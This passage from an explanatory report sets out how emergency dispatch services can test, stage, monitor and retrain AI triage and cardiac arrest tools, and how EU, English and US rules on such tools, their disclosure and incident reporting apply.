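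Review can become a penalty for overriding the model. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, a practice Green lists among those that researchers should evaluate. If only disagreement creates paperwork, busy staff will learn to agree with the model. A service could reduce that pressure by also reviewing a random sample of cases in which the dispatcher followed the model. When the dispatcher and the model disagree, the reviewer could see the two proposed patients without being told which one the software picked.

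## Introducing a learning system in stages

Staff catch only some of a model's mistakes, so a service should find as many as possible before the model affects anyone's care. Control rooms have introduced conventional software one function or one district at a time. With a learning system, they can also control how much the output affects care, from no effect when the system runs on recordings of old calls to full effect in routine use.

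Existing guidance covers parts of this path. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) lists DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, as the one for small pilots in live care. Researchers who follow it report how the tool fits into staff's work, how staff interact with it, and what changed between versions. It doesn't set criteria for when a model is good enough for the next stage. The paper also proposes a longer sequence, in which monitoring after launch can lead back to retraining or a new trial. The table adapts that idea to a control room.

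| Stage | Entry test | Stop rule | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past calls | The service has linked calls to outcomes recorded elsewhere | The model adds nothing to what staff already detect | None needed, as no patient is affected |
| Silent mode | The model did well on calls from a later period | Calls go unprocessed, or accuracy is far below the earlier result | Disconnect the model |
| Randomized trial, lower-risk patients | The silent run found patients the tool could have helped | An independent committee sees signs of harm | Hide the output from everyone |
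| Limited live use | Staff decided better with the tool in the trial | A monitored figure crosses a limit set in advance | A supervisor switches the tool off or restores the old version |
| Wider use | The model passed a silent run at the new site or on the new patient group | The same limits, checked for each site and group | Return that site or group to silent mode |

A service can use these ways back only while it has enough practiced staff to work without the model.

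### Past calls

In their 2019 study, Spangler and colleagues trained an early version of the Swedish model on calls from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on calls from 2018. This is a stricter test than setting aside random calls from the same years, because callers and habits have had time to change. They compared the model with the nurses' priorities on three hospital outcomes using the *C-index*, the chance that a patient who had the outcome got a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. The nurses' priorities scored 0.51 to 0.66, and the model scored 0.70 to 0.79 using only dispatch data.

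The figures were lower for the version in the MADLAD trial, at 0.58 to 0.75 across four outcomes. The outcomes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But MADLAD's patients were all in the lower-priority group, and patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. A service should therefore test a model on the patients it will be used for, not on all callers.

Old records can make this difficult. The 2019 study left out 30,465 of 68,668 records (44%), including 6,340 patients whom the crew did not take to hospital and 4,529 whose journey did not end at an emergency department. These omissions matter less if the tool only ranks patients who will all get an ambulance. They would matter more if it were meant to identify callers who don't need one, because the test would leave out many of those callers.

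A good result in one place may not hold in another. Fosset and colleagues describe a study in which models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment were almost no better than chance at other hospitals. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 dispatch studies that developed models had tested them on independent data or checked their *calibration*, meaning whether about 20% of patients given a 20% risk go on to have the outcome.

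### Silent mode

In silent mode, the model runs on live calls but staff don't see its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using this stage to measure how often inputs are missing, how long each result takes, and how many alerts staff would receive. A silent run at full call volume before the trial would probably have revealed that Copenhagen's server was too small. Tests on recorded calls don't expose such problems. Fosset and colleagues describe an eye-disease model that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where it rejected photographs taken in poor light and timed out on slow internet connections.

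A British team used this approach for a tool that detects signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team reviewed the hidden results afterwards and used them to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

A silent run can also show how much a tool could help. For a cardiac arrest alert, researchers should count the arrests that the model flags and staff miss, because those are the only additional arrests an alert could help staff recognize. A silent run just before the Copenhagen trial would have shown how few there were, and the researchers could have planned a larger trial.

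Counting those arrests requires finding out what happened to the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found on the spot. No formal guidance exists on how to run such an evaluation, although a project called CANAIRI is writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

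Silent mode can't show how staff will respond. Copenhagen's model would have passed a silent run, but its alerts made no clear difference. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, make the same point about AI in hospitals generally. When staff act on a prediction, the service has to evaluate their actions as well as the prediction.

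### How many calls are enough

In the Copenhagen trial, 0.66% of calls were about a cardiac arrest. At that rate, a service needs about 46,000 calls to observe 300 arrests. Blomberg and colleagues put the city's usual volume at 130,000 calls a year, so this would take about four months, though calls came in faster during the trial. If the model were down for a quarter of calls, as Copenhagen's was, observing 300 arrests with it running would take nearly six months.

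The next table shows what the wait buys, for a model that detects 85% of the arrests observed.

| Arrests observed | Calls needed | Time at 130,000 calls a year | 95% margin of error on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,600 | 2 weeks | ±13 points |
| 100 | 15,000 | 6 weeks | ±7 points |
| 300 | 46,000 | 4 months | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 152,000 | 14 months | ±2 points |

The rule of thumb for a voice agent's missed emergencies applies to rare harms. After *n* calls without the harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. If a harm occurs in a share *p* of calls, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A service therefore needs about 30,000 calls without the harm to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If the harm happens once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the service needs about 47,000 calls.

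Only calls in which the tool could have caused the harm count toward the total. An alert that monitors every call would reach 30,000 calls in under three months, but a tool that diverts 20 callers a day would need four years to reach 30,000 diversions. The service can also count a diversion as harmless only if it finds out what happened to the caller.

The right number of patients for each stage depends on the tool. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts a staged framework from surgery to medical AI, rejects fixed counts. A model may have learned from millions of old records even though no one has tested it in live care.

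### Randomizing where mistakes do less harm

A trial can show whether staff make better decisions with the tool than without it. The MADLAD trial limited the risk by including only lower-priority patients who were already due to get an ambulance, so the tool could delay help but not deny it.

A monitoring committee watched for safety problems and found none, but dispatchers saw the scores in only 969 comparisons before exclusions. By the 3/*n* rule, the tool could still cause serious harm as often as about once in 320 comparisons. Spangler and colleagues concluded that researchers could safely try similar tools on higher-risk patients. The trial supports doing so cautiously, with a separate silent run and monitoring committee, but it was too small to establish that this is safe, and Lee and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high.

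Researchers can't stop an emergency call to ask for consent. The Swedish ethics authority let the MADLAD team write to patients afterwards and offer to remove them from the trial. One refusal removed a whole comparison, so the team lost 250 of its remaining 1,495. Anyone planning a similar trial should recruit about a fifth more patients than the sample-size calculation gives.

Fosset and colleagues raise the serious objection that conventional randomized trials of AI take years, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. They propose a trial that new versions can join and old ones can leave under rules set in advance. They would also let low-risk models that have done well on outside data skip the trial and go straight to monitored use. That might suit a tool that transcribes calls for staff to check, but not one that sends callers away from the ambulance queue.

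Even a successful trial can't show everything that longer use would, such as whether staff start to depend on the tool once the researchers have gone. At first, one control room might rely on the tool for live calls while the others work as before. If the others then adopt it at different times, in random order, the service can compare rooms that have the tool with rooms still waiting for it.

### Drift and retraining

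Drift is a change over time in callers, records or practice that can make a model less accurate. It could come from a wave of flu or from new nurses who write their notes differently. The Swedish team froze its model when the main trial began, so the researchers always knew which version dispatchers were using. The monitoring committee then tracked how closely patients' risk scores matched the NEWS that crews measured later, without looking at which group each patient was in.

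Early in the trial there were signs that accuracy might be slipping, so the team retrained the model on newer data on 1 December 2021. The team did so again on 1 June 2024, when the second region joined, and both times changed only the data. The trial therefore tested a method for building and updating a model, which is closer to what a service would adopt than any single version.

Spangler and colleagues found no steady decline in the correlation between score and NEWS after the updates. The average monthly change was about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01. But that interval allows for a fall of 0.01 a month, which would add up to 0.3 over the 30 months between updates, enough to make most risk scores useless. The trial is therefore only modest evidence that a model can go that long without retraining. Other evidence is scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found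 limited direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Services also have to choose their own alarm limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that many recommend monitoring but that standards for how often to check and when to act remain incomplete. Suppose a service takes 130,000 calls a year, its model detects 85% of cardiac arrests, and managers investigate whenever the measured share falls below 80%. If they check every month, with about 71 arrests each time, chance alone will set off the alarm about one month in ten. If they check every quarter, a false alarm will come about once in 11 years, and they will still catch a true fall to 75% about 95% of the time. However, a failing model may then run for three months before anyone acts, so faults that show up faster, such as missing inputs, need daily checks.

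A new version can be worse than the old one. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a hospital finds that its sepsis model has become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. It turns off the alerts for that group, corrects the model, and runs the new version silently for seven days before switching it on. Seven days would be too short for a cardiac arrest model. A service that receives 130,000 calls a year would see about 16 arrests in that time, so it could measure the model's sensitivity only to within about 17 percentage points. A week's test would reveal a version that crashes or doubles the number of alerts, but not one that misses an extra tenth of arrests.

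The service could instead run both versions on recordings of the latest 300 arrests and a sample of other calls before the silent week. This takes hours rather than months, and because both versions process the same calls, the test will reveal fairly small differences between them. The recordings must not be among those used to train either version. Automatic retraining, with no such check by a person, has little support from live use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that the evidence for it comes mostly from old, simulated or synthetic data.

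### When a useful tool distorts the evidence

Once staff act on a model's output, the records no longer show what would have happened without it. If a patient with a high risk score gets an ambulance sooner, the crew may give oxygen before the patient gets worse. The patient then looks less ill in the record, and the high score looks like a mistake. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that managers can misread this as drift. A model retrained on such records may also rate similar patients as low risk and rank them lower, so they would lose the early ambulance that had kept them well.

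During the MADLAD trial, dispatchers saw scores for only about 4% of potentially eligible patients, so the tool could have changed the care of few patients in the data for its next update. If dispatchers had seen a score for every patient, the tool might have changed the care of anyone in that data.

When a service diverts callers instead of sending ambulances, its ambulance records can miss some of the errors. Suppose a service diverts 1,000 callers, 20 of whom are seriously ill. Twelve of the 20 call again and get an ambulance, five go to hospital by car, and three die at home. Ambulance records contain only the 12, so the error rate appears to be 1.2% instead of 2%. If developers then train the next version on patients whom ambulances took to hospital, as in the 2019 Swedish study, the other eight are missing from the data.

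A service can protect itself by continuing to hide the tool's output for a random share of patients. In an invented example, 30% of high-scoring patients during the silent run were seriously ill when the crew arrived. The tool has now been in use for a year, with its output still hidden for one patient in ten.

| | Output shown | Output hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 4,500 | 500 |
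| Seriously ill when the crew arrived | 900 (20%) | 150 (30%) |

The second column shows that high scores still indicate the same risk as before, and that the tool is probably preventing some patients from getting worse. The first column alone would suggest that the model had become less accurate. If both columns had fallen to 20%, the likely explanation would be drift or a change in who was calling. The hidden group is also the safest source of data for retraining.

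The MADLAD committee pooled both groups when it checked for drift. Pooling avoided revealing the trial's result early, and it probably did little harm because so few patients were affected. A service that uses a tool permanently should check the hidden group separately.

If the tool works, patients lose its benefit when its output is hidden. At MADLAD's pace of about 40 comparisons a month, hiding the output for one in ten would result in one fewer correct choice about every four months. That loss is small, but four hidden comparisons a month are too few to learn much from, so small services would have to hide more or pool their results.

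Poursoltan and colleagues mention a way to measure an alert's effect without withholding it from any patient who qualifies. Researchers compare patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only the first triggered alerts. The comparison measures the alert's effect near the threshold, though not for patients whose scores are far from it.

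Using the tool can change patients' vital signs on arrival, hospital admission and survival, which makes these outcomes less reliable for evaluating the model. A cardiac arrest remains an arrest however quickly staff respond, so evaluators can still use a national registry to check how many the model detected.

### Callers whom the model may serve less well

A model's average sensitivity can hide a dangerous gap between groups of callers. If a model detects 86% of cardiac arrests for most callers but only 60% for the 5% who speak another language, its overall sensitivity is still about 85%. A silent run with 300 arrests would include only about 15 from that group, so the estimate of the group's sensitivity would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points or more. A service that handles 130,000 calls a year would need about seven years to observe 300 arrests in the group.

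There is reason to expect such gaps. Lee and colleagues describe a follow-up study of Copenhagen's model, which found that the cardiac arrests the model missed often involved language barriers, misleading descriptions of symptoms, or reports that the patient was breathing normally. The 18 studies in their review reported callers' languages and demographics incompletely, so they give little idea of how large the gaps are. A technology officer raised similar concerns in Seattle in 2019.

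Speech recognition is one likely cause. Engineers measure its accuracy by the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. On simulated French emergency calls, the general-purpose system Whisper had an error rate of 35.8%, according to Lee and colleagues. Another system's rate fell from 24.8% to 16.1% after further training on emergency dialogue. This large improvement suggests that speech recognition will make more errors with callers whose speech is rare in the training data.

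Word error rate is only a rough guide to safety. A transcript can get most words right but lose the "not" in "he's not breathing". A model can also sort calls fairly well from a poor transcript, because callers repeat themselves. Services should therefore measure missed emergencies and delays for each group, and use word errors to help explain them. Slurred speech needs special attention because it can be a lasting disability or a symptom of the stroke the caller is reporting.

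The MADLAD trial provides some direct evidence on age and sex. Among patients with the same risk score, age and sex did not help predict NEWS, so the score did not consistently overstate or understate the risk for women or older adults. Of the 41 types of complaint, only fever and difficulty breathing helped predict NEWS beyond the score. But the trial included only adults with a valid Swedish personal identification number, which many visitors and recent arrivals lack. The model also used nurses' notes rather than audio, so a caller's accent could have affected the score only through what the nurse understood and typed.

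A service can collect evidence on small groups faster by pooling recordings of cardiac arrest calls with other services that use the same model. Scripted test calls, which can reveal a voice agent's mistakes, can also help if the actors include people with speech disabilities. Actors may not sound like frightened callers, but the script keeps the medical facts the same, so any difference in the model's response must come from how the person speaks. If the model performs much worse for speakers of one language, the service could leave it off for calls in that language until the developer has fixed it. Those callers would get the ordinary interview, which must be no slower or less thorough than before.

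### An illustrative plan for a cardiac arrest alert

The following illustrative plan is for an invented service with 130,000 emergency calls and about 850 cardiac arrests a year. The numbers assume a model as accurate as Copenhagen's. A cardiac arrest alert can't start with lower-risk patients, so the plan limits what the alert can do. It prompts the dispatcher to ask whether the patient's chest is rising, but it can't lower a call's priority or end the interview.

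1. Past calls, three months. Engineers run the model on a year of recordings it was not trained on, with arrests identified from a registry. It goes forward if it detects at least 80% of arrests and flags no more than 3% of other calls. A gap of more than 10 points for any group with at least 50 arrests has to be explained first.
2. Silent mode, about four months. The run ends after 300 arrests. The model passes if it processed 99% of calls, detected at least 240 of the arrests, and averaged no more than 12 false alerts a day. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% would meet the detection requirement about 99 times in 100, while one with 75% would meet it about 3 times in 100. If it fails, engineers disconnect it and return to the recordings.
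3. Randomized trial, about 13 months. The computer hides half of the alerts. Detecting a halving of missed arrests takes about 750 eligible arrests in each group, which would take this service three years alone, so it recruits two others of the same size. The researchers also record the time to the first chest compression. An independent committee examines the results five times. If it used the usual 5% test at each look, it would find a difference by chance in about 14% of trials of an alert that had no effect, so it sets a stricter limit. If it finds harm, the services hide all alerts the same day.
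4. Limited live use, one year. The service goes ahead only if the trial found a benefit. One control room uses the alert, with one in ten alerts still hidden. On randomly chosen shifts, staff know that the alert is off, which shows whether they have come to rely on it. If sensitivity falls below 80% in any quarter, the model returns to silent mode while engineers look for the cause.
5. Wider use. Each additional control room begins with its own silent run. Engineers test every new version on recordings of the latest 300 arrests and keep the old version installed in case they need it.

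The first four stages take more than two and a half years, and the developer will probably release a better model before they end. The service can test that model on the recordings and run it silently alongside the current one, then add it to the trial as a third group. If the trial shows no benefit from any version, the service turns the alert off and spends the money on teaching staff to start chest compressions sooner.

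## Legal duties, disclosure and incident reporting

Suppliers and ambulance services have legal duties that depend on the country and on what the software is for. The EU has the most detailed rules for emergency calls, but most of them don't apply yet. No law requires a service to follow the illustrative plan for a cardiac arrest alert.

### Which tools the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI used for purposes it lists as high-risk. Point 5(d) of the list, in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers AI for dispatching emergency services, prioritizing calls, and triaging emergency patients.

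A tool can be classed as high-risk under EU law even when a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe software, much like Copenhagen's, that transcribes a live call, compares it with past calls, and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency. The Commission considers this software high-risk because it helps to classify the call. The same reasoning would apply to the Swedish ranking tool and to prompts like Seattle's.

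According to the European Commission's examples, software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk, even if it picks out keywords. A program can highlight "chest" in a transcript without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it flags the word as a possible sign of a medical emergency.

Some other tools are hard to classify. The guidelines use the definition of an emergency call from telecoms law, in which the caller is asking the emergency services for help. The rules may therefore not cover a voice agent on a non-emergency line, although some of its callers will have emergencies. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so London's 1992 dispatch system might not have counted as AI.

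### What suppliers and services must do

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. An ambulance service that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

| | Supplier (provider) | Ambulance service (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Identify and reduce risks, test the system, document its data, and state its accuracy in the instructions | Assess the effect on people's rights, register the use, and tell staff |
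| Human oversight | Build in ways to interpret, override and stop the system | Give the job to trained people with the authority to do it |
| Logging | Make the system record events automatically | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| In use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, tell callers, and suspend the system if it seems dangerous |

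A public service's impact assessment must describe who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The service doesn't have to run a trial or measure how often the tool is wrong about the service's own callers. Suppliers of emergency call software can certify their own products, unless the product is a medical device that needs an outside assessor.

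### Dates in force in December 2026

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them by 16 months through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The current dates are:

- **2 August 2026:** most transparency duties took effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the postponement does not cover them.
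- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties start for the uses on the list, including emergency calls.
- **2 August 2028:** they start for AI that is high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device.
- **2 August 2030:** public authorities' older systems must comply, even if their design has not changed.

The transparency duties are meant to help people recognize when they are dealing with AI (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). A voice agent in an EU control room must therefore already make clear that it is a machine. The duty to tell callers about a model that advises the call-taker in the background starts only in December 2027, but data protection law already requires services to explain how they use personal data.

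A system already on the market stays exempt until 2030 unless its design changes significantly, and new copies of it are exempt too. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining on newer data counts as such a change, so a service that is unsure might leave an aging model alone, although retraining it would be better for patients.

### Safety cases in England

England regulates health software partly through two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organization that puts the software into use. Each party must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, and keep a *hazard log* of what could go wrong. It then writes a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

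One hazard of a cardiac arrest alert is that the model stops without anyone noticing. The log would list the cause (such as lost audio), the possible effect (a call-taker treats the lack of an alert as reassuring), and how likely and severe this is. It would also list a precaution, such as playing a test call every few minutes, and the evidence that it works. A good reason for having two standards is that the manufacturer can test the alarm, but only the service can show that its staff know what to do when it sounds.

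The 2018 versions of both standards were written mainly for conventional software, and NHS England has been reviewing them. Until a revision deals with learning systems directly, a service can add drift and retraining to its hazard log.

A tool may also be a medical device, depending mainly on the purpose its manufacturer states. Software that shows ambulances on a map is not a medical device, but software that interprets a patient's symptoms to suggest a diagnosis or level of urgency probably is. If so, its manufacturer must register it with the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator. Under Britain's older classification rules, manufacturers can certify much of this software themselves.

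### Federal and local rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, provided that it advises a health care professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions did not qualify for this exemption. In January 2026 it relaxed the guidance in some respects, for example for tools that offer only one recommendation.

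A cardiac arrest alert fits the exemption poorly because a dispatcher has seconds to act and can't inspect the model's reasoning, and because many American call-takers are not health care professionals. It is less clear whether the FDA would regard a prompt to transfer a caller to a nurse as diagnosis at all.

Cities, counties and states run emergency call centers, so disclosure depends largely on local rules. Seattle, which has a surveillance ordinance, publishes impact assessments of technology it considers a high risk to privacy. Many other places have nothing comparable.

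A voluntary quality assurance standard published jointly by two professional associations, APCO and NENA, recommends that call centers review at least 2% of calls. For Lake County's voice agent, the minimum would be 700 of its first 35,000 calls. A review of that size could find no missed emergencies even if there were 100 among the 35,000. In Europe, EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* advises call centers to review their practices before the Act's rules apply.

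### What Seattle's assessment asked

The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment Corti Assistant (Pilot)* (2026) shows what a published assessment can reveal. It covers Corti's app for ambulance crews, not the Corti prompts that divert callers. It is dated 31 August 2026, and the pilot was due to begin that month.

The crew still takes notes by hand while the app transcribes the conversation with the patient. A crew member corrects the transcript. A language model then extracts details such as blood pressure and medicines and links each one to the transcript. The crew member checks the result and pastes it into the medical record. The department hopes to save time, avoid misspelled drug names, and record when each measurement was taken.

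The form has useful questions about what data the app collects, who can see the data, which laws apply, and whether patients can refuse. A reader learns that the app can't write to the medical record by itself and that patients can opt out by saying so. Readers of the form therefore know far more about the app than callers knew about the diversion prompts.

The department's answers on the form are weakest on whether the app works. Asked for research showing the expected benefits, the department cites none and notes only that hospitals and doctors' offices have used such software for years. It responds to the request for metrics by saying that it will analyze the data with Corti, but it names no measure and no error rate at which it would end the pilot. It also doesn't explain how a crew should report a dangerous mistake, even though errors in health care can be "life impacting", according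 to the assessment.

The pilot's main safeguard is that people check the output twice, but the same busy crew member may do both checks, relying on the same memory of the conversation. Outside reviewers would struggle to do better because the pilot does not keep recordings. The department could have actors read scripted interviews and count the wrong drugs, wrong doses and missing negatives in the finished notes. It could also time the work, since handwriting, correcting a transcript and checking a summary might take longer than typing.

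The notice to patients is also misleading. Crews are to tell them that none of their information "will be stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists". But Corti stores the transcripts in its own cloud for a period that the assessment doesn't specify, and its employees may see them with the department's permission.

Regulators in England would probably treat this app more strictly than a simple transcriber. In 2025 NHS England advised that software that generates summaries as well as transcripts is likely to be a medical device.

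### Which rules would have exposed earlier failures

The table compares these rules with three failures from earlier sections, as if the rules had been fully in force at the time.

| Failure | EU AI Act | England's safety standards | Seattle's assessment form |
|---|---|---|---|
| London's untested standby server, 1992 | Probably not | Yes, if the log included it and someone asked for test results | No |
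| Diversion prompts with no measured effect on callers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Diversion prompts that callers didn't know about | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

The AI Act's provisions on fallbacks cover the resilience of the AI system itself and don't require a control room to practice working with paper cards. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closer by requiring ambulance services to plan for emergencies and hold exercises. That law was already in force when London's dispatch software failed on New Year's Day 2017, yet the control room's staff had seldom practiced on paper. The duty to hold exercises is of limited use if nobody sets how often they must take place.

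A tool can comply with all three sets of rules even if nobody has measured its effects on callers. An EU supplier must state how accurate its system is, but a model can correctly identify callers who meet the criteria for a nurse line, and some of them can still come to harm after being sent there. An English safety officer should ask what happens to diverted callers, but the standards don't specify how many to follow up. The Seattle department completed its form without giving any of the requested metrics.

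Rules are better at exposing undisclosed tools, because it is easy to check whether a service has published a notice. From December 2027, EU services must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and public authorities must register its use in a database. In England, even a thorough safety case may remain unpublished.

### Why harm from a wrong priority goes unreported

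Under the AI Act, a supplier must report serious incidents to the national authority, including deaths to which its system contributed indirectly. The report is usually due within 15 days of the supplier or the service becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. Latvia's central bank lists draft EU guidance on these reports. The duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until then.

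In England, staff record patient safety incidents in a national NHS system and can report faulty devices to the MHRA. In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Ambulance providers must report too, but a separate 911 center may not have to. These US duties apply only if the software is legally a device.

All of these reporting systems depend on someone noticing the harm. A failed server is obvious, but a patient who waits too long because their priority was set too low looks like any other patient in the queue. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a tool's mistakes seriously harm 100 patients. The service learns what happened to 50 of them, staff question the original priority in 20 of those cases, and in 10 they check what the tool recommended. At most 10 reports result, even if everybody is honest. Each of these steps is a real obstacle.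 The patient may die in a hospital that never contacts the control room, or a reviewer may blame the call-taker without knowing that the tool displayed a prompt.

The legal time limits for reporting an incident start only when somebody becomes aware of it, so a service that doesn't follow up its callers can leave incidents undiscovered without missing a deadline.

Services can review certain cases automatically, without waiting for someone to suspect a problem. These could include any patient who calls again and gets a higher priority, or who dies within a day of getting a low one. The reviewer needs to know which version of the model was running, what it recommended, whether staff saw the recommendation, and what they did. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this, because legal claims can last for years. In Seattle, the lawsuit over a 2022 call was still producing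 settlements in 2026.

### Do heavy duties delay useful tools?

More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Their complaint was fair, because suppliers were supposed to be able to show compliance by following official technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden had been heavier than expected.

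Ambulance services can also argue that delay affects patients. Judging by the trial's results, if paperwork had delayed the Swedish tool by a year, about 28 ambulances would have gone to a less sick patient when they could have gone to a sicker one. A small service also has few people who can write a risk assessment, and those people may also run the control room.

But nobody knew that the Swedish tool helped until researchers tested it. Copenhagen's alerts had looked at least as promising on recordings, yet delaying them by a year would have done patients little or no harm that the trial could detect. Before a trial, a service can't tell whether its tool will help. Testing also produces much of the evidence that the rules require. The AI Act lets services reuse an earlier impact assessment in similar cases, so 20 control rooms that buy the same alert needn't each write one from scratch.

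The complaint is most justified when paperwork doesn't help anyone judge whether a tool is safe. Seattle's 17-page assessment covers the environmental impact of language models but gives no error rate. A two-page form that required an error rate and a threshold for stopping the pilot would be less work for the department and more useful to patients.
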